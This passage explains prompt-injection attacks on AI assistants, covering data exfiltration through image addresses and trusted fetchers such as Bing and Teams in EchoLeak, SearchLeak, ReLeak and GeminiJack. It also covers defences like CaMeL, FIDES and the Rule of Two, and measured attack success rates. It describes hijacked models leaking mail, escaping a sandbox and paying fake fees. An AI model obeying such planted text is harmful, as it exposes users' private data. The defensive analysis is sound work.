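The workshop's organiser could obtain the meeting titles because the user had asked the assistant to reply. Most attackers can't count on a reply. An attacker's text may make an assistant read private email into its context, but the attacker still hasn't seen the email. To steal it, the attacker also needs an outlet, which is any route from the assistant to a place the attacker can read. In the Miggo attack, the outlet was a calendar event. Many other attacks use a web address, and the component that requests it often belongs to the assistant's own maker.

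### How an address carries data

A web address names a server and a file to request from it. When a browser loads a picture from `example.com/photos/beach.jpg`, it connects to example.com and requests that file. The server usually records each request in a log, even if the file doesn't exist. If the browser requests `example.com/dentist-at-ten.jpg`, the server may have no such picture, but its owner can read "dentist-at-ten" in the log. Loading something from an address therefore sends the text of the address to whoever runs the server.

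An assistant can leak data this way without permission to send anything. Many chat applications convert the model's output from Markdown, a simple formatting notation, into headings, links and pictures. The browser loads a picture as soon as it appears, whereas a link does nothing until the user clicks it. The model only has to write the picture's address in its answer, which requires no tool call, so the user sees no request for approval. SoylentNews describes markup as a workaround that attackers adopted because Copilot and most other assistants have a guardrail against sending emails or submitting web forms.

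An address can hold far less data than a mailbox, but an attacker may not need much. The Gemini researchers fitted six meeting titles into one address, and a sign-in code may be only six digits long.

### The browser's list of permitted sources

A website can limit where the browser loads things from by sending a content security policy along with the page. The policy lists permitted sources, with separate entries for pictures, scripts and other kinds of content. An entry for pictures might look like this:

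`img-src 'self' pictures.example`

The browser will then load pictures only from the page's own site and from pictures.example. If a hijacked assistant writes the address of a picture on the attacker's site, the browser won't request it, so nothing appears in the attacker's log. Like a parameterised query, the policy works without recognising an attack, so the browser doesn't have to determine whether "dentist-at-ten" is private.

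But the policy governs only the browser's own requests. Suppose pictures.example runs a service that shrinks pictures from other sites. Anyone can give it an address, and its server downloads the picture and returns a smaller copy. The data can then leave in two steps:

1. The browser asks pictures.example to shrink a picture whose address is on the attacker's site and contains the private data. The policy allows this because the browser is connecting to pictures.example.
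2. The server at pictures.example requests the picture from the attacker's site, which logs the address.

The second request comes from a server, so the browser can't detect or block it. Security engineers call an attack "server-side request forgery" when it makes a server send a request the attacker chose. Much like Gmail when it receives a valid token, the server in this example receives an address to fetch but no record of whose instructions led to the request.

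Large technology companies run many services that fetch URLs, such as search engines and link previews, and it is natural for them to trust their own domains. According to SoylentNews, Copilot had blanket permission to send requests to Microsoft's domains.

### Three disclosures about Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have found this kind of outlet in Microsoft 365 Copilot more than once. The table compares three disclosures and gives the official identifiers the security industry uses to track flaws.

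| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-124115 (picture), CVE-2026-124132 (file), CVE-2026-78501 (code) |
| Entry point | An email | A link | An email |
| What the user has to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click the link | Ask Copilot an ordinary question |
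| Outlet | A picture requested through Microsoft Teams | A picture requested through Bing | A picture requested through Bing; a link in a generated file; code that Copilot runs |
| Fixed | By 11 June 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Picture: 15 November 2026; file: 11 November; code: 17 September |
| Known use against customers | None, according to Microsoft | None reported | None that the researchers know of |

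EchoLeak and ReLeak are zero-click attacks. The victim doesn't open the attacker's email or click anything in it, but they must still use Copilot in a way that brings the email into Copilot's context.

#### EchoLeak

Aim Security, the company that found EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It published the details only after Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

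*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how one email got past several protections. Its wording evaded Microsoft's detector for injected instructions. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed reference-style Markdown links, which give the address separately from the link text. The attack used this format for an image, so the browser requested the address without a click. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's site, so the attack sent the request through a Teams service that the policy allowed.

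Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. They mean that it worked on a product companies were using, not that anyone had used it in an attack. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had addressed the problem "before our customers were impacted" and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but Aim's researchers didn't report any victims either.

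Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. That is a lot of skilled work, but an attacker who found such a flaw could use it against many companies.

#### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website. Copilot ran text in the link as the user's request, a technique Varonis had first encountered with Reprompt, its earlier attack on Copilot Personal. An attacker could send the link by email, Slack or WhatsApp, so the attack didn't need a hostile email in the mailbox, and scanning incoming email wouldn't have been enough to stop it.

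The request told Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of a picture. To guard against this, Microsoft's application wrapped Copilot's output in a code block, which makes the browser display markup as plain text instead of acting on it. But the application added the code block only once the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser requested the picture before the protection took effect. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two things happens first.

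The content security policy still blocked pictures from the attacker's site, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search lets people supply the address of a picture to search for. Bing's server then requests the picture to analyse it. In the demonstration, that request sent the attacker the title of an email containing a security code. Varonis says an attacker could also have reached the calendar and the company's files, because Copilot searches everything the user is allowed to read.

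Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses. If Copilot hadn't run the text in the link, the attacker couldn't have put a picture in the answer. If the code block had arrived in time, the browser wouldn't have requested the picture. If Bing hadn't fetched the address, the policy would have stopped the data from reaching the attacker.

Bing's role in SearchLeak shows how hard it can be to assign blame. Searching by image is a normal feature that requires Bing to fetch the image, but Varonis counts it as a security flaw. It advises companies to treat any permitted site that fetches URLs for its users as a possible way for data to leak. The other two weaknesses were more clearly Copilot's own, so SearchLeak was partly an ordinary web bug and partly a failure in how the components were combined.

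Microsoft patched the flaw earlier in June, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. SoylentNews dates the patch to 9 June, the Tuesday before Varonis published.

#### ReLeak

The team that discovered EchoLeak joined the network-security company Cato Networks in September 2025, when Cato bought Aim. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more ways the team found to steal data through the same product using an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts.

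Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* that Copilot refused when the email gave it a direct order but complied when the email presented the same step as a routine business requirement. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions didn't stop these attacks. The refusals suggest that Copilot had some resistance to crude injections, but an attacker could get around it with polite, bureaucratic wording.

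Once Copilot was following the email, the data could leave in three ways.

The first flaw again involved a picture. Copilot put confidential information into the picture's address, and Bing passed it on by requesting the picture from the attacker's server. Cato reported all three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, so this one was reported within about ten weeks of the SearchLeak fix. This attack and SearchLeak may have used different Bing features, but Microsoft had evidently not made Bing a safe destination for whatever Copilot wrote.

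The second outlet was a file that the email made Copilot create. The file contained a link with confidential data in the address. After Copilot saved the file to the company's online storage, Microsoft's own background software requested the link. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

A content security policy for the chat page can't prevent this, because the request doesn't involve the page. Punto Informatico adds that it could happen after the conversation had ended. A user might therefore not notice the theft, even if they watched Copilot's answer closely or closed the window in alarm.

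The third was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks outgoing network traffic, according to Microsoft's documentation. The researchers found a way around the block, and the program sent the data directly to an outside server.

This last flaw doesn't fit neatly into the AI integration gap, because the sandbox failed to enforce its own rule. The file outlet is a clearer example. Copilot was supposed to create documents, and Microsoft's background software was supposed to process them. The flaw was that a stranger's email could influence an address that trusted software would later request.

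Each outlet worked without the others, so when Microsoft closed the interpreter in September, the other two stayed open until November. An attacker might combine them, though the researchers didn't demonstrate all three running together. Microsoft fixed the picture flaw last, between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported it, depending on which day in the reporting period Cato sent the report.

Customers could do little to shorten that wait. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). This is convenient once a fix exists, because nobody can forget to apply it. Until then, a company's main option is to restrict what Copilot can read or do.

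### GeminiJack and a change to the architecture

Google's enterprise search had a similar flaw. In December 2025, the security company Noma published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, which lets employees search their company's email, calendars and documents together. An attacker could put instructions for Gemini in a shared document, email or calendar invitation and wait for an employee's ordinary search to retrieve them. The instructions were to look for confidential material and include it in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the material to the attacker.

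The entry point and the user's role were much the same as in EchoLeak. The data took a simpler route out, because the browser contacted the attacker's server directly rather than through a trusted service. A strict content security policy could have stopped that request.

Google's fix covered more than the channel through which the data left. According to Noma, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related product also affected by the flaw, work with the systems that retrieve and index documents. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-based process as Gemini Enterprise to retrieve and combine information.

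Separating products, like separating contexts, can reduce the number of data flows. It is a better repair than blocking one address because it can prevent attacks nobody has thought of yet. But people use Gemini Enterprise because it can draw on many sources in one answer, so a stranger's document and a private email can presumably still end up in the same context. The public description of Google's change is too brief to show what now limits the influence of one on the other.

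### Is it futile to close outlets?

Writing about Copilot, SoylentNews argues that because models can't reliably distinguish their users' instructions from a stranger's, companies add makeshift protections to limit the consequences, and researchers keep getting past them. Cato's researchers are similarly pessimistic, saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak and that the old weakness "gains more ways out" as Copilot gains ways to act.

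The three disclosures give this argument some support. Microsoft closed a route through Teams, and a year later Varonis found one through Bing. Soon after Microsoft fixed that, Cato found another route through Bing and two that didn't use pictures in the chat. Those two depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Customers wanted both abilities for good reasons, but each gave attackers a new way to get data out.

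The repairs still helped. Each one removed a route that researchers had shown to work, and an attacker who had discovered the same route would have had to find another. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses at once, so a proper repair to any of them would have stopped it. Some repairs block more attacks than others. Stopping Copilot from running text from links blocks only attacks that begin with a link, while stopping Bing from fetching addresses that Copilot has written blocks every attack that sends data out through Bing, however it begins.

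The list of disclosures is also weak evidence of how well repairs work overall. Researchers publish the routes they find open and seldom mention the ones they tried and found closed. Three disclosures in 18 months could mean that Copilot is as easy to attack as ever, or that researchers now have to search much harder. Aim's three months of work on EchoLeak would be a useful baseline, but a comparison needs the same figure for later attacks. AI agents would complicate that comparison, because they can reduce the effort of searching even if the product has improved. Microsoft can use such agents too, and may find some open routes before anyone else does.

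The stronger reason for pessimism is that the company has to close every outlet, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose the company closes each outlet correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it has closed them all is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, with five outlets, and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, with 20. The risk grows even if the company is no more careless than before, because each feature it adds is another chance to make a mistake.

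If a team makes the same wrong assumption about several outlets, such as that anything on a Microsoft domain is a safe destination, they can all fail together. One good rule can also close several at once.

Such a rule would need to cover a whole type of outlet instead of the one address a researcher reported. The application could refuse to load any picture whose address the model had written, whatever the domain. That would have stopped pictures from leaking data in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. A milder version would remove suspicious addresses from an answer. The file outlet would need the same rule for links that background software opens, and the interpreter would need a sandbox with no network access.

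Under these rules, Copilot might not be able to show a picture it had found on the web, and a program that needed current exchange rates couldn't download them. A company might reasonably accept these limits for an assistant that reads everyone's email, and loosen them for one that reads only public documents.

The claim of futility is therefore too strong, but it is a fair criticism of repairs that block one address at a time. As a practical improvement, Varonis suggests checking permitted domains for services that fetch addresses. The same check would make sense before a company adds a feature. Copilot's document generator, for example, didn't look like a way to send messages, but following a generated file through Microsoft's own systems could have revealed that something there would open the file's links.

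## Defences placed between the assistant and its tools

Closing one channel through which data can leak stops leaks through that channel, but the model may still follow a stranger's instructions using any channel left open. Software between the model and its tools can check each tool call before it runs. Some defences make an attack less likely to succeed, while others block an outcome regardless of what the model does.

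To tell them apart, suppose an attacker has fooled the model into producing exactly the tool calls the attacker wants. A classifier that missed the hostile invitation can no longer help, but a rule against emailing anyone outside the user's contacts still works. In its security guidance for companies, OpenAI similarly states that policy controls must stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing aims its makers didn't intend). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives developers a rule of thumb that supports the same standard: whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a model's error or an attacker's text.

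### Google's layers

Google's June 2025 post on Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app describes training that hardens the model, plus five further layers of defence. In April 2026, Gavish also listed rules on the order in which the assistant may make tool calls.

| Layer | What it does | Effect once the model has followed planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Model hardening | Trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions | None |
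| Classifiers | Filter out emails and files that seem to contain such instructions | None |
| Security reminders | Surround the content with instructions to keep to the user's task | None |
| Address sanitisation | Keeps outside images from loading and removes suspicious links | Still closes those outlets |
| User confirmation | Asks before risky actions, such as deleting an event | The user can refuse |
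| Tool-chaining rules | Forbid certain sequences of tool calls | Still block those sequences |
| Notifications | Tell the user that a defence has stopped an attack | None |

Gavish classifies address sanitisation, user confirmation and tool-chaining rules as deterministic. A central policy engine applies them from fixed settings, so Google can change a rule quickly without retraining a model. He gives no example of a tool-chaining rule, but one that stopped Gemini from creating an event visible to others just after it had read an outsider's invitation would have blocked Miggo's attack.

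A deterministic rule can still be weak. Gavish's examples include blocking text that matches a known pattern, but an attacker can avoid the block by rewording the text. Google's link check uses Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, which may not yet flag a site the attacker has just set up.

The rule on images is stronger because Gemini displays no images from outside addresses, so nothing has to judge whether an address looks suspicious. Google said EchoLeak's image technique therefore didn't apply to Gemini. Six months later, Noma published GeminiJack, an attack that leaked data through an image address in Gemini Enterprise, which Google's post didn't cover.

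Gavish also explains that Google tests a defence by collecting known attacks, generating variants of them, and running the variants against apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off, which is a sensible way to measure what it contributes. He reports that hardening reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell from 50% to 40% or from 5% to almost nothing. Variants of known attacks may also be easier to stop than attacks by someone who studies the defence, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

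### CaMeL and a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), it builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans the task without ever reading outside text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

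Suppose the user says, "Send Ana my free times on Tuesday." The privileged model sees that sentence and a description of the tools, and writes a short program, simplified here:

```
events = list_events("Tuesday")
times = quarantined_model("List the free times", events)
address = find_contact("Ana")
send_email(to=address, body=times)
```

The rest happens in four steps:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches Tuesday's events and stores them under the name `events`, without showing them to the privileged model.
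2. The quarantined model reads the events and returns the free times, which the interpreter stores as `times`.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value of where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, a policy (a short function written in advance) checks the recipient, the text and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose one of Tuesday's events is a stranger's invitation, with instructions to send the week's meetings to its organiser. The instructions may influence the quarantined model, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores in `times`. The program already sets Ana as the recipient of `times`, so the invitation can't change the recipient or add a second email.

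Planted text can still corrupt the times. The quarantined model might report that the user is busy all afternoon, and Ana would propose another day. *PIPES* (2026) calls attacks "state corruption" when the planted text looks like ordinary data but misleads the assistant about the situation. The paper proposes a defence that checks whether a source has enough authority for what it claims. A stranger's invitation, for example, could establish when the stranger's own event starts, but not that the user's dentist has cancelled.

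The quarantined model could also fill `times` with the titles of private meetings, and Ana would receive them. The software can prevent this by accepting only a list of start and end times. This would also stop the workshop organiser who tries to get titles along with free times. A free/busy lookup would be simpler because no model would read the event descriptions, but a fake event could still make the user look busy.

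The program fixes the name "Ana", but the software still has to find her address, which also needs protection. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program gets Bob's email address by having the quarantined model read a message channel. If an attacker could post there that Bob had changed his address, the program would run exactly as written and send the attacker the message meant for Bob. A fixed plan can't prevent that, so CaMeL also tracks where data comes from. A policy can then require the address to come from a trusted source, such as the user's contacts.

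*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policy checks, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, so a task can fail halfway through. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, examines the whole program before running any of it. If it finds a path that violates a policy, it describes that path to the privileged model, which can then revise the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

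### FIDES and labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model plan one step at a time and attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. Anything the model produces from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

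Microsoft illustrates the confidentiality label with a case that involves no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the assistant has read both emails, the software labels its reply with the people who may read both:

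{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't on the list, so the assistant can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could send the reply automatically. The label doesn't depend on whether the reply mentions sales, so the system will sometimes hold back a harmless message.

FIDES uses the labels to enforce two policies. A consequential action, such as creating an event, requires a trusted context. Data may go only to people listed on its label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of these conditions for tools that send data out. That exception lets the user send Ana the free times even if she can't read the calendar, because the decision to send them came from the user. The exception doesn't apply to a planted instruction,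 because any context that contains one is untrusted.

A single email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted, so the assistant can't take consequential actions for the rest of the task. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted data in variables. The model receives a name such as `#read_emails_0` and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. It can also open the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted.

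A quarantined model is a compromise. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the event. The planning model queries the quarantined model about whether there is a request, and the software restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", a second query extracts the date, time and guests, which go straight into the calendar tool. A hostile email could still cause a false event, but a single "yes" cannot carry an instruction to search the mailbox.

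A stranger could still infer from a declined invitation that the user is busy, as with the simpler private and public labels. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would, in practice, mean that once the assistant had read private data, it could do nothing that outsiders could see.

### The loss in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases (*AgentDojo*, 2024). One of its four parts, Workspace, simulates email, a calendar and cloud storage. Ordinary code determines success by checking, for example, whether the assistant sent an email (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

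Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an assistant without defences. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding untrusted text alone, and to none when its policies were also on.

The table shows the share of tasks that each assistant completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column covers tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant finds, such as acting on a request in a file.

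| Part of AgentDojo | No defence | FIDES with policies | Loss in percentage points | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 16.0 | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 29.0 | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 46.3 | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 45.7 | 42.9% |

According to the paper, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant that has to obey the same policies but can't hide data in variables. However, the average across the four parts falls from about 84% for an assistant with no defences to 50% for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, later put the loss at up to 30% for FIDES and CaMeL. Their smaller figure probably comes from counting every task equally, which gives more weight to Workspace, the largest part.

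Workspace is the part closest to a real mailbox and calendar, and it had the smallest loss. Only 5% of its tasks depend on the data, so much of the 16-point loss probably came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. A better model can reduce those mistakes. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the Travel tasks instead of 41%. But no model can recover tasks that the policy is meant to block, such as the many Banking tasks that tell the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions.

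The result of no successful attacks also relied on labels based on the benchmark's own attacks. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of those attacks used it, which ensured that the labels covered every attack in the test. A company that connects a real mailbox has no list of the fields attackers will use. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that its defence cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 0.79% with no loss in completed tasks. But that defence checked recordings of earlier runs, and it took the legitimate values from the benchmark's reference solutions.

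Defences that track the provenance of data have done well against attackers who adapt. In tests for *ROPE* (2026), an adaptive attack raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a detector, from 0% to 26.7%, but had little effect on defences that track provenance or fix the assistant's plan in advance. The same tests show that a strict check on origin blocks genuine payments along with fraudulent ones, because many ordinary tasks use a value from outside, such as the account number on a bill.

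Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to these designs. It credits an undefended assistant with every task it completes, although a careful product would ask the user for approval before each consequential action. They instead counted the tasks an assistant could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the undefended assistant completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the labels and policies, so it can choose steps that comply with the policies.

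Counting this way reverses the ranking, and it is a fair measure for a product that asks before every such action. It is less informative about products that let users turn the questions off, because their users already get the full completion rate of an undefended assistant and accept the risk.

### When an email sets the task

Both designs suit requests in which the user has chosen the action and the recipient, such as "Send Ana my free times on Tuesday", but not requests such as "Do what Ana asks in her email", because planning that task requires reading the email.

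ROPE sorts requests only by the user's words. Some requests specify everything, while others name the action but leave a detail to outside content, as the request for free times does. In the second Ana example, the user leaves the action itself to the email. If someone else has written instructions into Ana's message, perhaps by taking over her account, those instructions then appear to have the user's approval.

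*The LLMbda Calculus* describes how CaMeL handled a similar task, which was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool and let the file's contents select the branch. The program never changed, so the design worked as specified, but whoever wrote the file controlled the assistant. Without policy checks, two attacks succeeded this way. Other designs failed on the same kind of task, and *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes that such tasks show a limit of information-flow defences in general.

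The software can still limit what the email can make the assistant do. Costa and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Ana's email could then trigger only an action on that list. Forwarding would still be risky unless the software restricted who could receive the email. If the software also sent replies only to Ana and attached only files she could already open, even a thief using her account would gain little from the request.

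The user could also read the email and approve it as a source of instructions, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. This leaves the decision to the person who knows what they meant to delegate, but it works only if that person reads the whole message, including any text the sender has hidden in tiny or white type.

### The Rule of Two as a simpler test

A developer who can't rebuild an assistant around CaMeL or FIDES can still restrict which risky capabilities it combines. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, allows an unsupervised agent only two of three such capabilities in a session. Meta's hypothetical email assistant could comply by processing email only from trusted senders, running in a test environment with no real data, or sending email only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

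The request for free times needs all three capabilities, because the assistant reads private events, some of which may contain strangers' text, and then sends an email. Under Meta's last arrangement, the assistant could email Ana if she was a trusted recipient. The email could also include the titles of private meetings, because this arrangement restricts an email's recipients but not its contents. The rule is much cruder than labels, but a developer can apply it in an afternoon with a list of the assistant's tools.

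Meta lets an agent switch configurations during a session, but only in one direction. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session also resets the count, but only if no outside text carries over. An assistant that saved a false bank detail to its memory on Monday would start Thursday's session with untrusted input already present.

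### First deployments

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that handles bug reports. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents publicly. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but then labels the agent's context private and blocks the public comment. Developers can set FIDES to request a person's approval instead of blocking the comment.

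Microsoft acknowledges that a tool with no label is treated as trusted and public. Forgetting to label the calendar therefore restores the old assumption that whatever is in the account is safe. Microsoft is considering a stricter default and has asked developers for their views.

In a later post, Microsoft describes experimental, opt-in support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant. GitHub's connector for agents now labels content from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and content from private ones "private" and "trusted". The labelling uses who can read content as a guide to who wrote it. This is convenient, and fairly safe where only invited people can write, but an invited colleague can paste in a stranger's text. Neither announcement covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak and ReLeak.

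Products that divide work among several agents can be vulnerable even when each agent is protected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the result as untrusted, but then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

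Each agent followed its own rules, but together they leaked data, as Gmail and a calendar can. The researchers propose sending instructions and outside data between agents separately and keeping the labels on the data. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and none with the new method. The flaw therefore seldom mattered in ordinary tests, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The new method reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

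### What a confirmation prompt has to show

All these designs sometimes require the user's confirmation, but a prompt that names only the service gives the user no basis for deciding. Gemini lists the events it is about to delete, which is better because the user can spot one that should be kept.

For an email, the user needs to see the full address and the exact text. Kolluri and colleagues recommend also showing where the data came from and how far the software trusts it. Microsoft suggests naming the people who would gain access. For the request about Tuesday, a useful prompt might say:

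> Send "Free 9–11 and 2–4" to Ana (address from your contacts)? Ana can't currently see your calendar. One of the events used came from an outside organiser.

The software should write the approval prompt from its own records. If the model writes it, an attacker who has fooled the model can also make the prompt misleading. The approval should apply only to the action on the screen. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini worked because the software took a "yes" meant for something else as consent. A separate button tied to one email would make this kind of attack harder.

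Even a good approval prompt fails if the user approves it out of habit. In Anthropic's test, few developers refused even a clearly dangerous command. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and try to reduce it by having the assistant ask less often. With o3-mini, the undefended assistant needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With FIDES, it needed about 19.

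Endorsement can further reduce the number of approvals. If a harmless email contains ten tasks for the assistant, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a careless endorsement does more damage than a careless approval, because it marks every line of the email as trusted.

Nobody has yet shown that people decide better when they see fewer prompts of this kind. Kolluri and colleagues ran their experiments without human approvers and assumed that a person would refuse any action that came from an attack. If real users refused as rarely as Anthropic's developers, most attacks that reached a prompt would succeed.

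It may therefore be safer to block the most damaging actions than to ask the user to approve them. An assistant that has read a stranger's text could lose the ability to send private mail to a new address, and a user who wanted to send it could do so from Gmail. The same applies to tasks that run overnight, when nobody is there to answer a prompt. The assistant can save a draft for the morning, which delays the email by a few hours but lets the user read it before it goes.

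## How large the risk is in tests and in practice

Making a user wait until morning for an email to go out is worthwhile only if attacks are likely enough. For data to leak, a hostile message has to arrive, the assistant has to fetch it, the model has to follow it, and the data has to get out. For one user, that gives roughly:

leaks per year = hostile messages per year × chance of retrieval × chance the model obeys × chance the data gets out

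Suppose a user receives one hostile message a year. The assistant retrieves half of such messages, the model follows the instructions in 2% of those retrieved, and one attempt in ten gets past the remaining defences. That gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001 leaks per user a year, or ten a year in a company with 10,000 staff.

Those numbers are invented, and the evidence for the real ones is uneven. Laboratory tests measure how often a model follows instructions in a hostile message. Demonstrations on live products show that all the steps of an attack can succeed together at least once. Only reports of criminal activity can show how many hostile messages people receive, and they rarely give a usable number.

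### How often a model obeys

In 2025, Google tested whether an email could make Gemini send a user's secrets to an attacker. Gemini could summarise the user's latest emails and send emails on the user's behalf. Google used a model to write conversations in which the user had mentioned private details, such as an invented passport number. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions, and the user asked Gemini to summarise it. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent the passport number to the attacker.

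Google used three automated methods to write the instructions. In two of them, the attacker could see a score for how likely the model was to comply and used it to improve the text. In the third, the attacker saw only the model's replies. Google then tested the resulting texts on 500 new conversations and reported the success rate of the best one from each method.

| How the attacker improved the text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
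|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, guided by scores | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Adding random fragments, guided by scores | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Rewriting, guided by replies | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

A real attacker would use whichever method worked best, so the highest figure in each column matters most. That figure fell from 98.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, after Google began training the models against these attacks. The 4.2% rate is impressively low, but an attacker who switched to the most effective method would have succeeded about 13 times as often.

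These rates describe the best text from a long search, so they don't mean that half of all hostile emails would have worked. Two of the methods also used scores that outsiders don't normally see. An attack counted as successful once the model made the tool call, but in a product that asks for confirmation, the user might still have stopped the email.

The 2025 figures are best treated as a baseline. The 720 failed attempts against Claude in July 2026 suggest that newer models resist such attacks better. The size of the improvement is unclear, because that test allowed an average of only ten attempts per scenario, involved programming instead of email and had an extra check switched on.

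Progress has also been uneven. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a website with hidden instructions telling AI agents to pay a fake licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave an agent the means to pay and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The 22 that didn't pay faced only one criminal's fixed text, which is a much easier test than a search for attacks that adapts to each model.

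### Will the assistant fetch the email?

In Google's test, the user asked about the hostile email, so Gemini was certain to read it. A real mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, and an assistant that searches them reads only a few. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied whether those few would include a planted text.

Many assistants search with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software compares the list for the user's question, u, with the list for each stored text, v, using a measure called cosine similarity:

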